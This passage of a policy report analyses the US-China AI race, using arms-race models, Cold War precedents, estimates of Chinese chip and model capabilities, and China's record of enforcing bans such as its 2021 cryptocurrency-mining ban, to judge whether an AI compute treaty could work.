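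What the leader offers the laggard also matters. Stafford and Trager found that money often fails because a leader that gets far enough ahead has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard can foresee this. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has to keep its side of the deal. They count relaxing export controls as a form of sharing. American policy since 2022 has moved in the opposite direction, denying a rival the chips that the United States would have to offer in such a deal. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which gives Chinese companies access to algorithms, is closer to the kind of deal they model.

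China would have to accept a great deal in return. In the model, the laggard lets the leader reach the transformative system first and relies on continued sharing until then. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent, since most countries agreed not to build the bomb and received help with civilian nuclear power. But those countries were mostly much weaker than the nuclear powers, and China is unlikely to see itself that way.

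### The missile gap

Countries have also raced against rivals that were much weaker than they thought. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal of intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev claimed that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of these missiles as early as 1959. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US government learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4, while the United States had 40.

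Khrushchev seems to have hoped that the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete, which in the invented game would mean believing that their w was below 0.19. Instead, they built missiles as fast as they could. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to secrecy. The Americans could not see the Soviet arsenal, believed they were behind, and behaved like the worried laggard in the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Moscow might have prevented the race by revealing its actual arsenal.

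The dates only partly fit this explanation. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, so it built most of them after it knew the Soviet Union had four. Some of those missiles were on order before 1961, and Washington could reasonably expect the Soviet Union to build more. Even so, a mistaken estimate of a rival's strength can start a programme that continues after the estimate is corrected. The Manhattan Project was an earlier example. Fear of a German bomb drove it at first, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known the Germans would fail. Yet the project continued, and kept taking unnecessary risks, after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

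Emery-Xu and colleagues use four cases to illustrate how secrecy and the size of the gap affect the risk that a laggard takes:

| What the rivals know | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own capabilities | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons programme | High risk: the missile race |
| Each other's capabilities | High risk: the space race after Sputnik | Low risk: countries without the bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

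The cases fit the model neatly, but the authors chose them as illustrations, and they differ in many other ways. South Africa was not racing the superpowers in any ordinary sense, and many countries without nuclear weapons have a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. It is also hard to tell beforehand which category a race belongs in. In the missile race, American estimates showed a large Soviet lead when the United States was actually ahead.

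For AI, the missile gap is a lesson about misjudging a rival's strength more than about the strength itself. American officials already disagree about the size of their own lead. If analysts overstate China's progress, the United States could start a programme that nobody cancels when better information arrives. If they understate it, the United States could refuse a deal that it would later want. Both mistakes would be easier to make if China concealed its largest clusters, as CSIS expects it to.

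### The ABM Treaty

In 1972, a decade after the missile gap, the same two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each of them only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A country that could protect its cities from nuclear retaliation would be free to attack, so city defences threatened the other side. Jervis gives the wish to prevent this threat as one reason for the agreement. Some supporters of arms control were happy to let each side defend its missile fields, because that protected its ability to retaliate.

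In 1961, when the Soviet Union had four land-based missiles, Washington would have gained little from a treaty limiting both sides. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in the number of these missiles. Once each country could build enough missiles to overwhelm the other's defences, both could see that they would spend a great deal and end up no safer. This matches the first row of the invented game's table, where a deal is most valuable when the rival is equal. It also lends some support to the view that China's progress could make Washington more willing to negotiate.

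We cannot tell from a single case whether Soviet strength produced the treaty, because the cost of the defences and doubts about whether they would work also favoured an agreement. The treaty also left both countries free to compete in other ways. They went on putting more warheads on each missile, and Jervis, writing in 1978, feared that accurate multiple warheads would again make it tempting to strike first. A cap on training compute could similarly lead companies and governments to compete by improving their training methods instead.

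Rivals also have to avoid war for long enough to reach a deal. Studies of earlier arms races disagree about how often they do. Some found that rapid arming tends to precede war. Later work, summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, found this for only some types of arms race, and not for nuclear ones.

### Who the players are and what they believe

The models do not show how fast a country will develop AI, because Emery-Xu and colleagues give each state a fixed research budget, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe assume that knowledge grows at a fixed rate. Both models can therefore explain why a strong rival might lead a country to do less safety work, but not why it might build more data centres. Building more is the other half of racing, and it was the more visible half in the missile race.

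Applying these models also requires deciding who is racing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, replacing two teams with five, under the same conditions as before and with all capabilities public, raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. There are two players if they are the American and Chinese governments, but several in each country if they are companies, and a treaty between the governments would still have to restrain all of those companies. Common rules for American companies could reduce the number of separate competitors, rather as a merger would, without China's consent. Kreps and colleagues note that the contributors to their edited collection do not share one definition of the race. One of the collection's editors, writing elsewhere with Colin Kahl, counted five separate races between the United States and China.

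Beliefs about danger matter most of all, and they are the hardest to observe. In the invented game, mutual restraint becomes stable when the chance of catastrophe from one country's racing passes 12 per cent:

10 × (1 − q) − 40q < 4, so q > 0.12

Experts on AI disagree about the probability of catastrophe by far more than the difference between 10 and 12 per cent. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and assign different payoffs to the same choices. Suppose that Washington and Beijing were equally strong, but Washington accepted the higher risk estimates of 20 and 30 per cent and Beijing the lower ones of 10 and 20 per cent. Beijing would race whatever Washington did. Washington would expect this and race as well, since its payoff would be −12 if it raced and −16 if it held back. It would race despite believing that there was a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. Greater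 American caution would not change the result unless China came to share it.

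## How far China's AI industry reaches and what its government is aiming at

Whether a rival makes a race dangerous depends on how strong it is and how much it wants to win. China's strength varies greatly across the AI industry. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy. It rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, and the two sides as level in AI models.

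### Chips

China is weakest in chips. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in September 2026 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million of them that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's average chip is worth about 0.6 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's about 3.9, so Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is:

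(1.5 ÷ 5.9) × (0.6 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 0.04

That is roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. At the extremes of Epoch's error ranges, Huawei reaches only 6 per cent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose figures the Hudson Institute cites, puts Huawei lower, at 1 to 2 per cent of American output. Both estimates leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors. They also measure what American companies can order, not what American factories can make, since TSMC produces Nvidia's chips mostly in Taiwan.

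Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory placed beside an AI chip's processor to feed it data quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Chinese-made HBM will supply only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Half of the total will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on old stock or smuggled parts. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

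Huawei nevertheless plans to have its next chip, the Ascend 960, ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Peddie reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) that the company also admits it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

Chinese manufacturers want to raise their output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips, from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, was more cautious, forecasting that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would produce 60,000 a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch found that even under optimistic assumptions about memory,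 Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 per cent as much in 2030 as Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### Computers, power, money and people

Data centres use chips for several years, so a single year's output can mislead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. By that estimate, China has added about 14 per cent as much compute as the United States. The investment research firm Bernstein gives the same percentage for 2025, according to World Journal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share of the world total at roughly 25 per cent, so Google alone probably owns more AI compute than all of China.

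The Chinese figures may be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems and information about Chinese computing is scarce. CSIS projected a much smaller gap for the end of 2025, with 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China, but its count does not distinguish slow chips from fast ones.

CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company statements that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. If its chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed, they would pass the 10²⁴-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty in under nine hours and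 reach 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. So even a country that is far behind in compute can have many computers that a treaty would need to cover.

China is ahead of the United States in electricity. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with about 4,300 in the United States, according to official statistics. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity that year and the United States about 50, although much of China's addition was solar and wind power, which run only part of the time. The chips at Horinger draw about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so a million H100-equivalents of these chips would need about 2.1 gigawatts, a very small fraction of what China adds in a year. Cheap and plentiful power lets China use inefficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

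American companies also spend far more on data centres. Goldman Sachs projected that Chinese internet firms would invest $70 billion in them in 2026, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the same year, according to the Financial Times. The ratio of ten to one is rough, because the American figure includes other kinds of investment and sites abroad, while the Chinese one leaves out state-owned companies. The gap in revenue appears similar. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

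The gap in researchers is much smaller. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 42 per cent of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China, but 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China. Those figures are now old, and they cover only published work, which many companies have since restricted. They suggest that China depends less on other countries for trained people than for chips, and that American laboratories depend heavily on people from China.

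### The gap between models

Organisations that have tried to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones include Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). DeepSeek also published an estimate for its V4 model, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built furniture.

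| Comparison | Lag | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models and best closed ones, on Epoch's combined index | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, on furniture assembly | About 7 months | 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 and the frontier, in DeepSeek's own judgement | 3 to 6 months | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 and the frontier, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months | April 2026 |
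| Chinese models and the frontier, on UK AISI's cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |

None of these figures measures the overall gap between the two countries. Epoch's index comparison sorts models by whether anyone can download the weights. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, but American companies publish some too, and some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed. UK AISI's figure does compare countries, but only on hacking tasks, and a model may be better or worse at hacking than at mathematics or writing. All the tests also cover only the models that developers make available, and a company may have a much better one that it uses only internally.

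The measured gap between Chinese and American models can depend heavily on the choice of test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports the results that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published when it announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the lag of open models by almost half. But private testers often run open models through outside companies, whose set-up may make the models perform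 worse than they should, so private tests may exaggerate the lag.

A lag of four to eight months is surprisingly short for companies with so little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese companies may be making up for this by employing talented researchers, distilling American models, or both. The lag may be growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the lag of open models grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, and CFR suggests that American companies are pulling ahead by using AI to develop their next models.

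Chinese laboratories could plausibly match existing American models during a six-month American pause, but they could not close a 25-fold gap in chip production, so American companies could still run far more copies of an equally good model. The first premise of the case for staying ahead is that China will catch up if the United States slows down. This premise is fairly well supported for models but poorly supported for compute.

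### Why solar panels are not chips

People who expect China to catch up in chips often point to solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail. In each case, China began with foreign technology it could buy or license, then built on a scale nobody else matched. Chipmaking also needs money, engineers and patient government support, all of which China has. Unlike those industries, it requires hundreds of extremely precise steps, some of which depend on machines that foreign governments will not let China buy.

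The most important of these machines do lithography, printing circuit patterns onto silicon with light. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, so SMIC uses older ones and builds up each pattern in several exposures, which is slower and riskier. Epoch puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half of the 224 million on the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch expects TSMC to keep a twofold advantage until 2030.

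Flaws are more costly in chips than in the other industries. A solar panel with a small defect still produces electricity, but one flaw can ruin a processor. If flaws fall at random on a wafer, the proportion of good pieces is about:

yield = e^(−flaws per cm² × area in cm²)

At a hypothetical rate of 0.3 flaws per cm², about 14 per cent of 6.65 cm² processors would work, compared with 30 per cent of 4 cm² processors. Those are roughly the sizes of the processors in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 chips, respectively, and Epoch thinks Huawei made the processors smaller so that more of them would work. A smaller processor does less work, however, so a factory with poor yields ends up with either fewer working chips or less powerful ones.

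Because the supply chain is long, success at one stage may also achieve little. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC and its partners could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if they used all their advanced capacity for them. Those processors would be useless without memory. Software can also be an obstacle. Epoch says that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for an earlier model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's.

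Sceptics have underestimated Chinese engineers before. According to CSIS, SMIC made chips in 2022 that experts had thought impossible to make with its older machines. China also came to lead in electric cars without first mastering petrol engines, which suggests that it could look for a way around EUV instead of copying it. Chinese companies expand quickly when they can get the equipment. SemiAnalysis forecasts, in figures used by Epoch, that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Huawei also connects thousands of weaker chips into one system, which makes more use of the skills that built the railways.

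China has the most difficulty with EUV lithography. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing its own EUV machine and aimed to use it for volume production by 2027. Epoch now expects Chinese EUV machines only after 2030, and analysts in World Journal's report say matching today's technology will take at least ten years and perhaps 50.

### The chips China does not buy

China does not appear to be importing as many chips as it can, although building enough of its own will take years. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Washington will license for sale to China. In November 2026, Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

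Beijing has discouraged the orders. Officials privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia while publicly questioning the security of its products, according to a World Journal report that relies on unnamed sources. Senior officials had taken offence when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly told large users of AI chips that anyone who refused Chinese ones was a traitor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) also reports that regulatory uncertainty has stalled H200 shipments, so American licensing may explain part of the shortfall.

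China is giving up a lot of compute. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would provide more compute than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Some companies get around the shortage by renting chips abroad or buying smuggled ones. Huawei has gained most from the policy. It expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

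Bessent's "many years" fits lithography well, slightly overstates the gap in finished chips, and does not apply to models. Epoch judges that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's and will stay there until at least 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind and that the real problem was making enough of them, which he expected to ease in about five years. Both men had a reason to shade their estimates, Liang to reassure his investors and Bessent to present the American controls as a success.

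### What Beijing says it wants

China's main AI policy is to get the technology widely used. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. It calls for AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China is meant to have an "intelligent economy". The targets measure how widely people and companies use AI, so China could meet them without building a system that outthinks every scientist, though such a system would be welcome under the plan.

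Some heads of Chinese AI laboratories are more ambitious. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal since its early days. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the final aim was superintelligence able to improve itself. Founders in both countries make such statements partly to attract staff and investors, but Alibaba is one of China's largest builders of data centres, so Wu is better able than most to pursue his aim.

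Dario Amodei's call to slow down AI development drew a response from Beijing in September 2026. His essay proposed cooperating with China on the pace of AI while continuing to limit China's access to chips. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" will only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a senior security official also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

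Beijing was rejecting a slowdown tied to containment. Guo said all parties should work together, and he neither offered nor ruled out a limit that would apply equally to both countries. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would wonder what cooperation on safety meant if Washington also restricted China's compute. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks, so the government takes some of the dangers seriously.

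### Racing for superintelligence, racing to deploy, or hedging

China may be racing for superintelligence. Its leading developers say they want AGI or something beyond it, its government is putting enormous resources into chips, and in September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. But the government may not share the developers' goals, and turning down H200s suggests that it isn't in a hurry. If it expected superintelligence by 2028, it would want every chip it could get now, but if it expected superintelligence in the late 2030s, it might well accept a few slow years to free itself of American suppliers.

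The AI Plus targets support a second reading, that China is racing to deploy AI across its economy, and DeepSeek's plans also fit it. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, all for running models for users rather than training them. That is half of Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of this chip. However, DeepSeek may prefer to keep training on Nvidia's chips after its trouble with Huawei's. Running models is also part of developing them, because companies now use models to generate much of their training material.

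A third possibility is that Beijing is hedging. It may want the economic benefits now, a chip industry that Washington cannot shut off, and laboratories close enough to the frontier to speed up if superintelligence turns out to be real. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in the autumn of 2026 that China was near enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, which complicates talks (VOA). Hedging could explain the refusal of H200s, the continued support for laboratories and the interest in safety talks, but it could also explain almost anything else Beijing might do.

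The public evidence fits deployment with a hedge better than an all-out race to superintelligence. But a country that hedges successfully can change its aims faster than it could build a chip industry from nothing, so the United States would need to watch for certain signs:

| Observation | If racing for superintelligence | If racing to deploy | If hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the best chips go | One or two laboratories, for training | Cloud companies, to serve users | Both, with no laboratory far ahead |
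| Licensed H200s | Large orders for those laboratories | Large orders for cloud companies | Few orders while Chinese chips improve |
| Newest model weights | Laboratories stop publishing them | Laboratories keep publishing them | Laboratories publish some and hold back the best |
| A mutual cap on training that leaves existing models free | Refusal, or demands for wide exceptions | Serious interest | Interest if Washington relaxes its chip controls |

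Washington could get the last of these observations by making such an offer, though Beijing might refuse out of distrust, whatever its aims. Where the best chips go would be harder to fake, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Huawei plans to have a training version of the Ascend 960 ready in early 2027. If most of the first year's supply went to a single laboratory, that would be the clearest sign yet of a race to superintelligence.

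## Can each government make its own companies and officials comply?

Governments that signed an AI treaty would need companies to obey it and officials to check that they did. Supporters of an agreement expect China to enforce it well, because Beijing can close a profitable industry by order. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any treaty, still expect the rule of law to make American companies more or less comply. Both governments have enforced rules that resemble parts of an AI treaty, and their records only partly support these expectations.

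### How a limit could fail inside China

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. It relies on each country having a regulator that is independent of political decisions and can stop a training run, revoke a licence or dissolve a company. Chinese regulators can be just as forceful, but they are not independent. In November 2020 they halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. They could do so because China's leaders supported it. If the leaders wanted a particular AI laboratory to succeed, the same regulators would find it very hard to stop that laboratory.

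Even if China's leaders sincerely wanted a limit, they would have to work through local officials. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the central government (the principal) relies on provincial and city officials (the agents) who have different interests and know more about what is going on. Those officials' careers depend partly on growth and investment, and AI companies bring both. Anhui province has backed the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou, one of the poorer provinces, has built up a data-centre industry. Officials there might warn a company before an inspection or send Beijing figures that falsely show compliance.

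The number of sites matters a great deal. Suppose that an official gains B by protecting a forbidden site and loses F if inspectors find it. If they visit k of n sites a year at random, the official does better to obey only if:

F × k/n > B, so F > B × n/k

If a government can inspect 50 sites and only 50 exist, a penalty slightly larger than the gain from evading a rule is enough to deter a company. If there are 5,000 sites and inspectors choose 50 at random, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain. Real inspectors improve their odds by following tips and electricity bills, but they still have more trouble with 5,000 sites than with 50.

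Beijing often responds with campaign-style enforcement, in which leaders order a short, intense drive and officials apply the rule more laxly once it ends. During the drive, leaders send teams from the capital to bypass local officials and make examples of offenders, so both k and F go up. Enforcement of China's existing AI rules also follows this pattern, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2025). Campaigns work best against things that are expensive to restart, such as a demolished steel furnace, whereas a chip that was switched off can easily be switched back on after the campaign.

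### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's closest precedent for a compute limit is its 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining. Miners of Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, earn rewards by running computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Like AI training, large-scale mining takes buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Miners measure the network's total computing power, or hashrate, in exahashes (10¹⁸ guesses) per second.

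Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated each country's share of bitcoin mining using location data from four mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and divide the rewards. The sample covered about 37 per cent of the network. Rauchs showed in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021) that China's share was already falling before the government announced its ban in June 2021. The Cambridge figures below end in January 2022. Later figures come from Hashrate Index, which tracks the industry, as reported in Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds* (2025) and Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026).

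| Date | China's share of world bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021, just after the ban | About 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| October 2025 | 14% |
| 2026 | 12% |

China's mining ban worked quickly at first. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, found that the world's hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, roughly China's share just before the ban. This fall is better evidence of a real shutdown than the mining pools' reports of zero activity in China, because miners can disguise their location, while the total hashrate falls only if machines are actually turned off. Much of the activity then moved abroad. By the end of August the United States had 35.4 per cent of the world's mining and Kazakhstan 18.1 per cent. By December the network had almost fully recovered, so one country's ban had little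 lasting effect on the total.

Some of the mining had probably never stopped. China's reported hashrate rose from zero in August to 30 exahashes per second in September, and Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) calls it unlikely that anyone could build or find that much hidden capacity in a month. It attributes the jump to miners who had kept working behind foreign proxy servers, which made them appear to be in other countries, and who later became confident enough to use local ones. They avoided detection by using small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. They were also used to moving. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent as miners brought their machines there for the rainy season's cheap hydropower.

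Although China's share of bitcoin mining has fallen, it may now do more bitcoin computing than it did before the ban. The Cambridge data imply a world hashrate of about 149 exahashes per second in January 2021. If it was similar that April, China's 46 per cent came to about 69. In 2026, when Bitcoinist put the world total at 953, China's 12 per cent came to about 114. The two sets of estimates come from different organisations, though, and China may still have fewer machines than before, since newer ones are much faster. But a treaty that capped AI compute would limit the amount of computing, and by that measure the ban has not held.

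South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) attributes the revival to cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some energy-rich provinces. Canaan, which makes mining machines, reported fast-recovering sales inside China. Almost five years after the ban, Beijing was still trying to get its own officials to enforce it. In February 2026 the central bank and seven other national bodies issued a notice that repeated the ban and put the state planning agency in charge of suppressing mining, according to U.Today's *China Enacts Fresh Crypto Crackdown* (2026). Fakti.bg's *China confirms ban on cryptocurrency transactions and mining* adds that the notice held regional authorities responsible for any revival.

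A compute limit would be easier to enforce than a limit on cryptocurrency mining in one way and harder in another. Mining machines work separately and need only a slow internet connection, so their owners can spread them over hundreds of sheds. Chips training a frontier model have to exchange data constantly, which favours large sites. But Beijing wanted to get rid of mining, while it wants AI in every industry. Under a compute limit, local officials would have to restrain companies that the central government has told them to encourage.

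### A banned gas and false smog readings

China has also had to enforce a treaty against many small factories. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop making CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Global emissions nevertheless started rising again around 2013. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby and colleagues, 2019) combined air measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of how the wind carries the gas. It estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. Eastern China's increase, most of which came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

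After scientists and campaigners drew attention in 2018 to the rise in CFC-11 emissions, Chinese authorities inspected foam makers across the country. Park and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that the region's emissions had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 level and slightly below the 2008–2012 average. Once the violation became an international embarrassment, China ended most of it within about a year. Factories had broken the rule for several years before that, and the measurements cannot show whether officials in Beijing knew.

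Shandong and Hebei were also among the places where local officials under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The government had replaced air pollution monitors that local officials could influence with automatic ones that sent their data straight to Beijing, on different dates in different cities. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used this change to measure how much the old readings had understated pollution across China. There was no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day a city changed its monitors, so any jump in the reported figures would reveal earlier tampering.

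The jump was 35 per cent for PM10, which is dust and soot in particles of up to 10 micrometres, and it lasted. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had been about 26 per cent too low:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.26

Automation did not end cheating. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the air intakes of automatic monitors, and a court later convicted them. But tampering with a machine takes more effort and leaves more evidence than writing down a lower number.

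An AI agreement could borrow this method by having power meters and chips in data centres report directly to the central government or to international inspectors. That would help with dishonest local officials, but only at sites the inspectors already know about. A meter in a registered data centre can't detect an unregistered one, whereas an air monitor picks up smoke from every factory nearby, including illegal ones.

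### What China's AI filing system can do

The Chinese government has more experience checking AI models than these cases might suggest. A 2024 technical standard sets out how developers must test public models before registering them under the rules Sheehan describes. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses. Developers need at least 2,000 test questions and a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

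Provincial offices receive the filings and pass them to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The regulator said that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and many more have done so since. Hundreds of companies have submitted to a detailed technical check. This enforcement is steadier than a campaign, probably in part because the party is always concerned about what people can read.

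However, the system exists mainly to control content. It covers services that companies offer to the public, so a laboratory can train a far more powerful model for its own use without filing anything. It tests a model's answers but does not limit training compute. When a developer meets the standard, inspectors learn that its model avoids politically dangerous subjects, but not whether it could help to build a better AI.

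Still, the filing system gives Beijing a list of developers, officials who have handled their models, and companies used to asking permission. To enforce a compute limit, Beijing would have to check companies when they start training a model rather than when they release it, and its officials would have to inspect data centres instead of text. Provincial offices would then be checking companies that their own provinces had invested in.

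### Chips smuggled past American controls

The United States has struggled to enforce its own controls on chip exports to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would fill 14 clusters of 10,000 chips, each able to reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty within days.

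CNAS estimated the number of smuggled chips by extrapolating from known cases, using a computer model that ran through many possible combinations of two smuggling routes. On one route, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on to China. On the other, a cloud company outside China acts as a front, buying large quantities from manufacturers and re-exporting part of them. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, so this only weakly supports the estimate. The median estimate is that smuggling supplied about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

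The smugglers' methods were often crude, such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about $55 million a year to enforce the controls. CNAS thinks the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made $140 million. The White House asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026, which would still be small compared with the trade it has to police.

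These figures make American capacity look worse than it would be under a treaty. Most of the smuggling happens in countries where American inspectors have no authority, and the chips are going to China, whose government doesn't mind receiving them. If China had signed an agreement to track chips, its customs officers could look for the same shipments. But smugglers would have a stronger motive, since a strict limit would raise the price of every chip outside the system.

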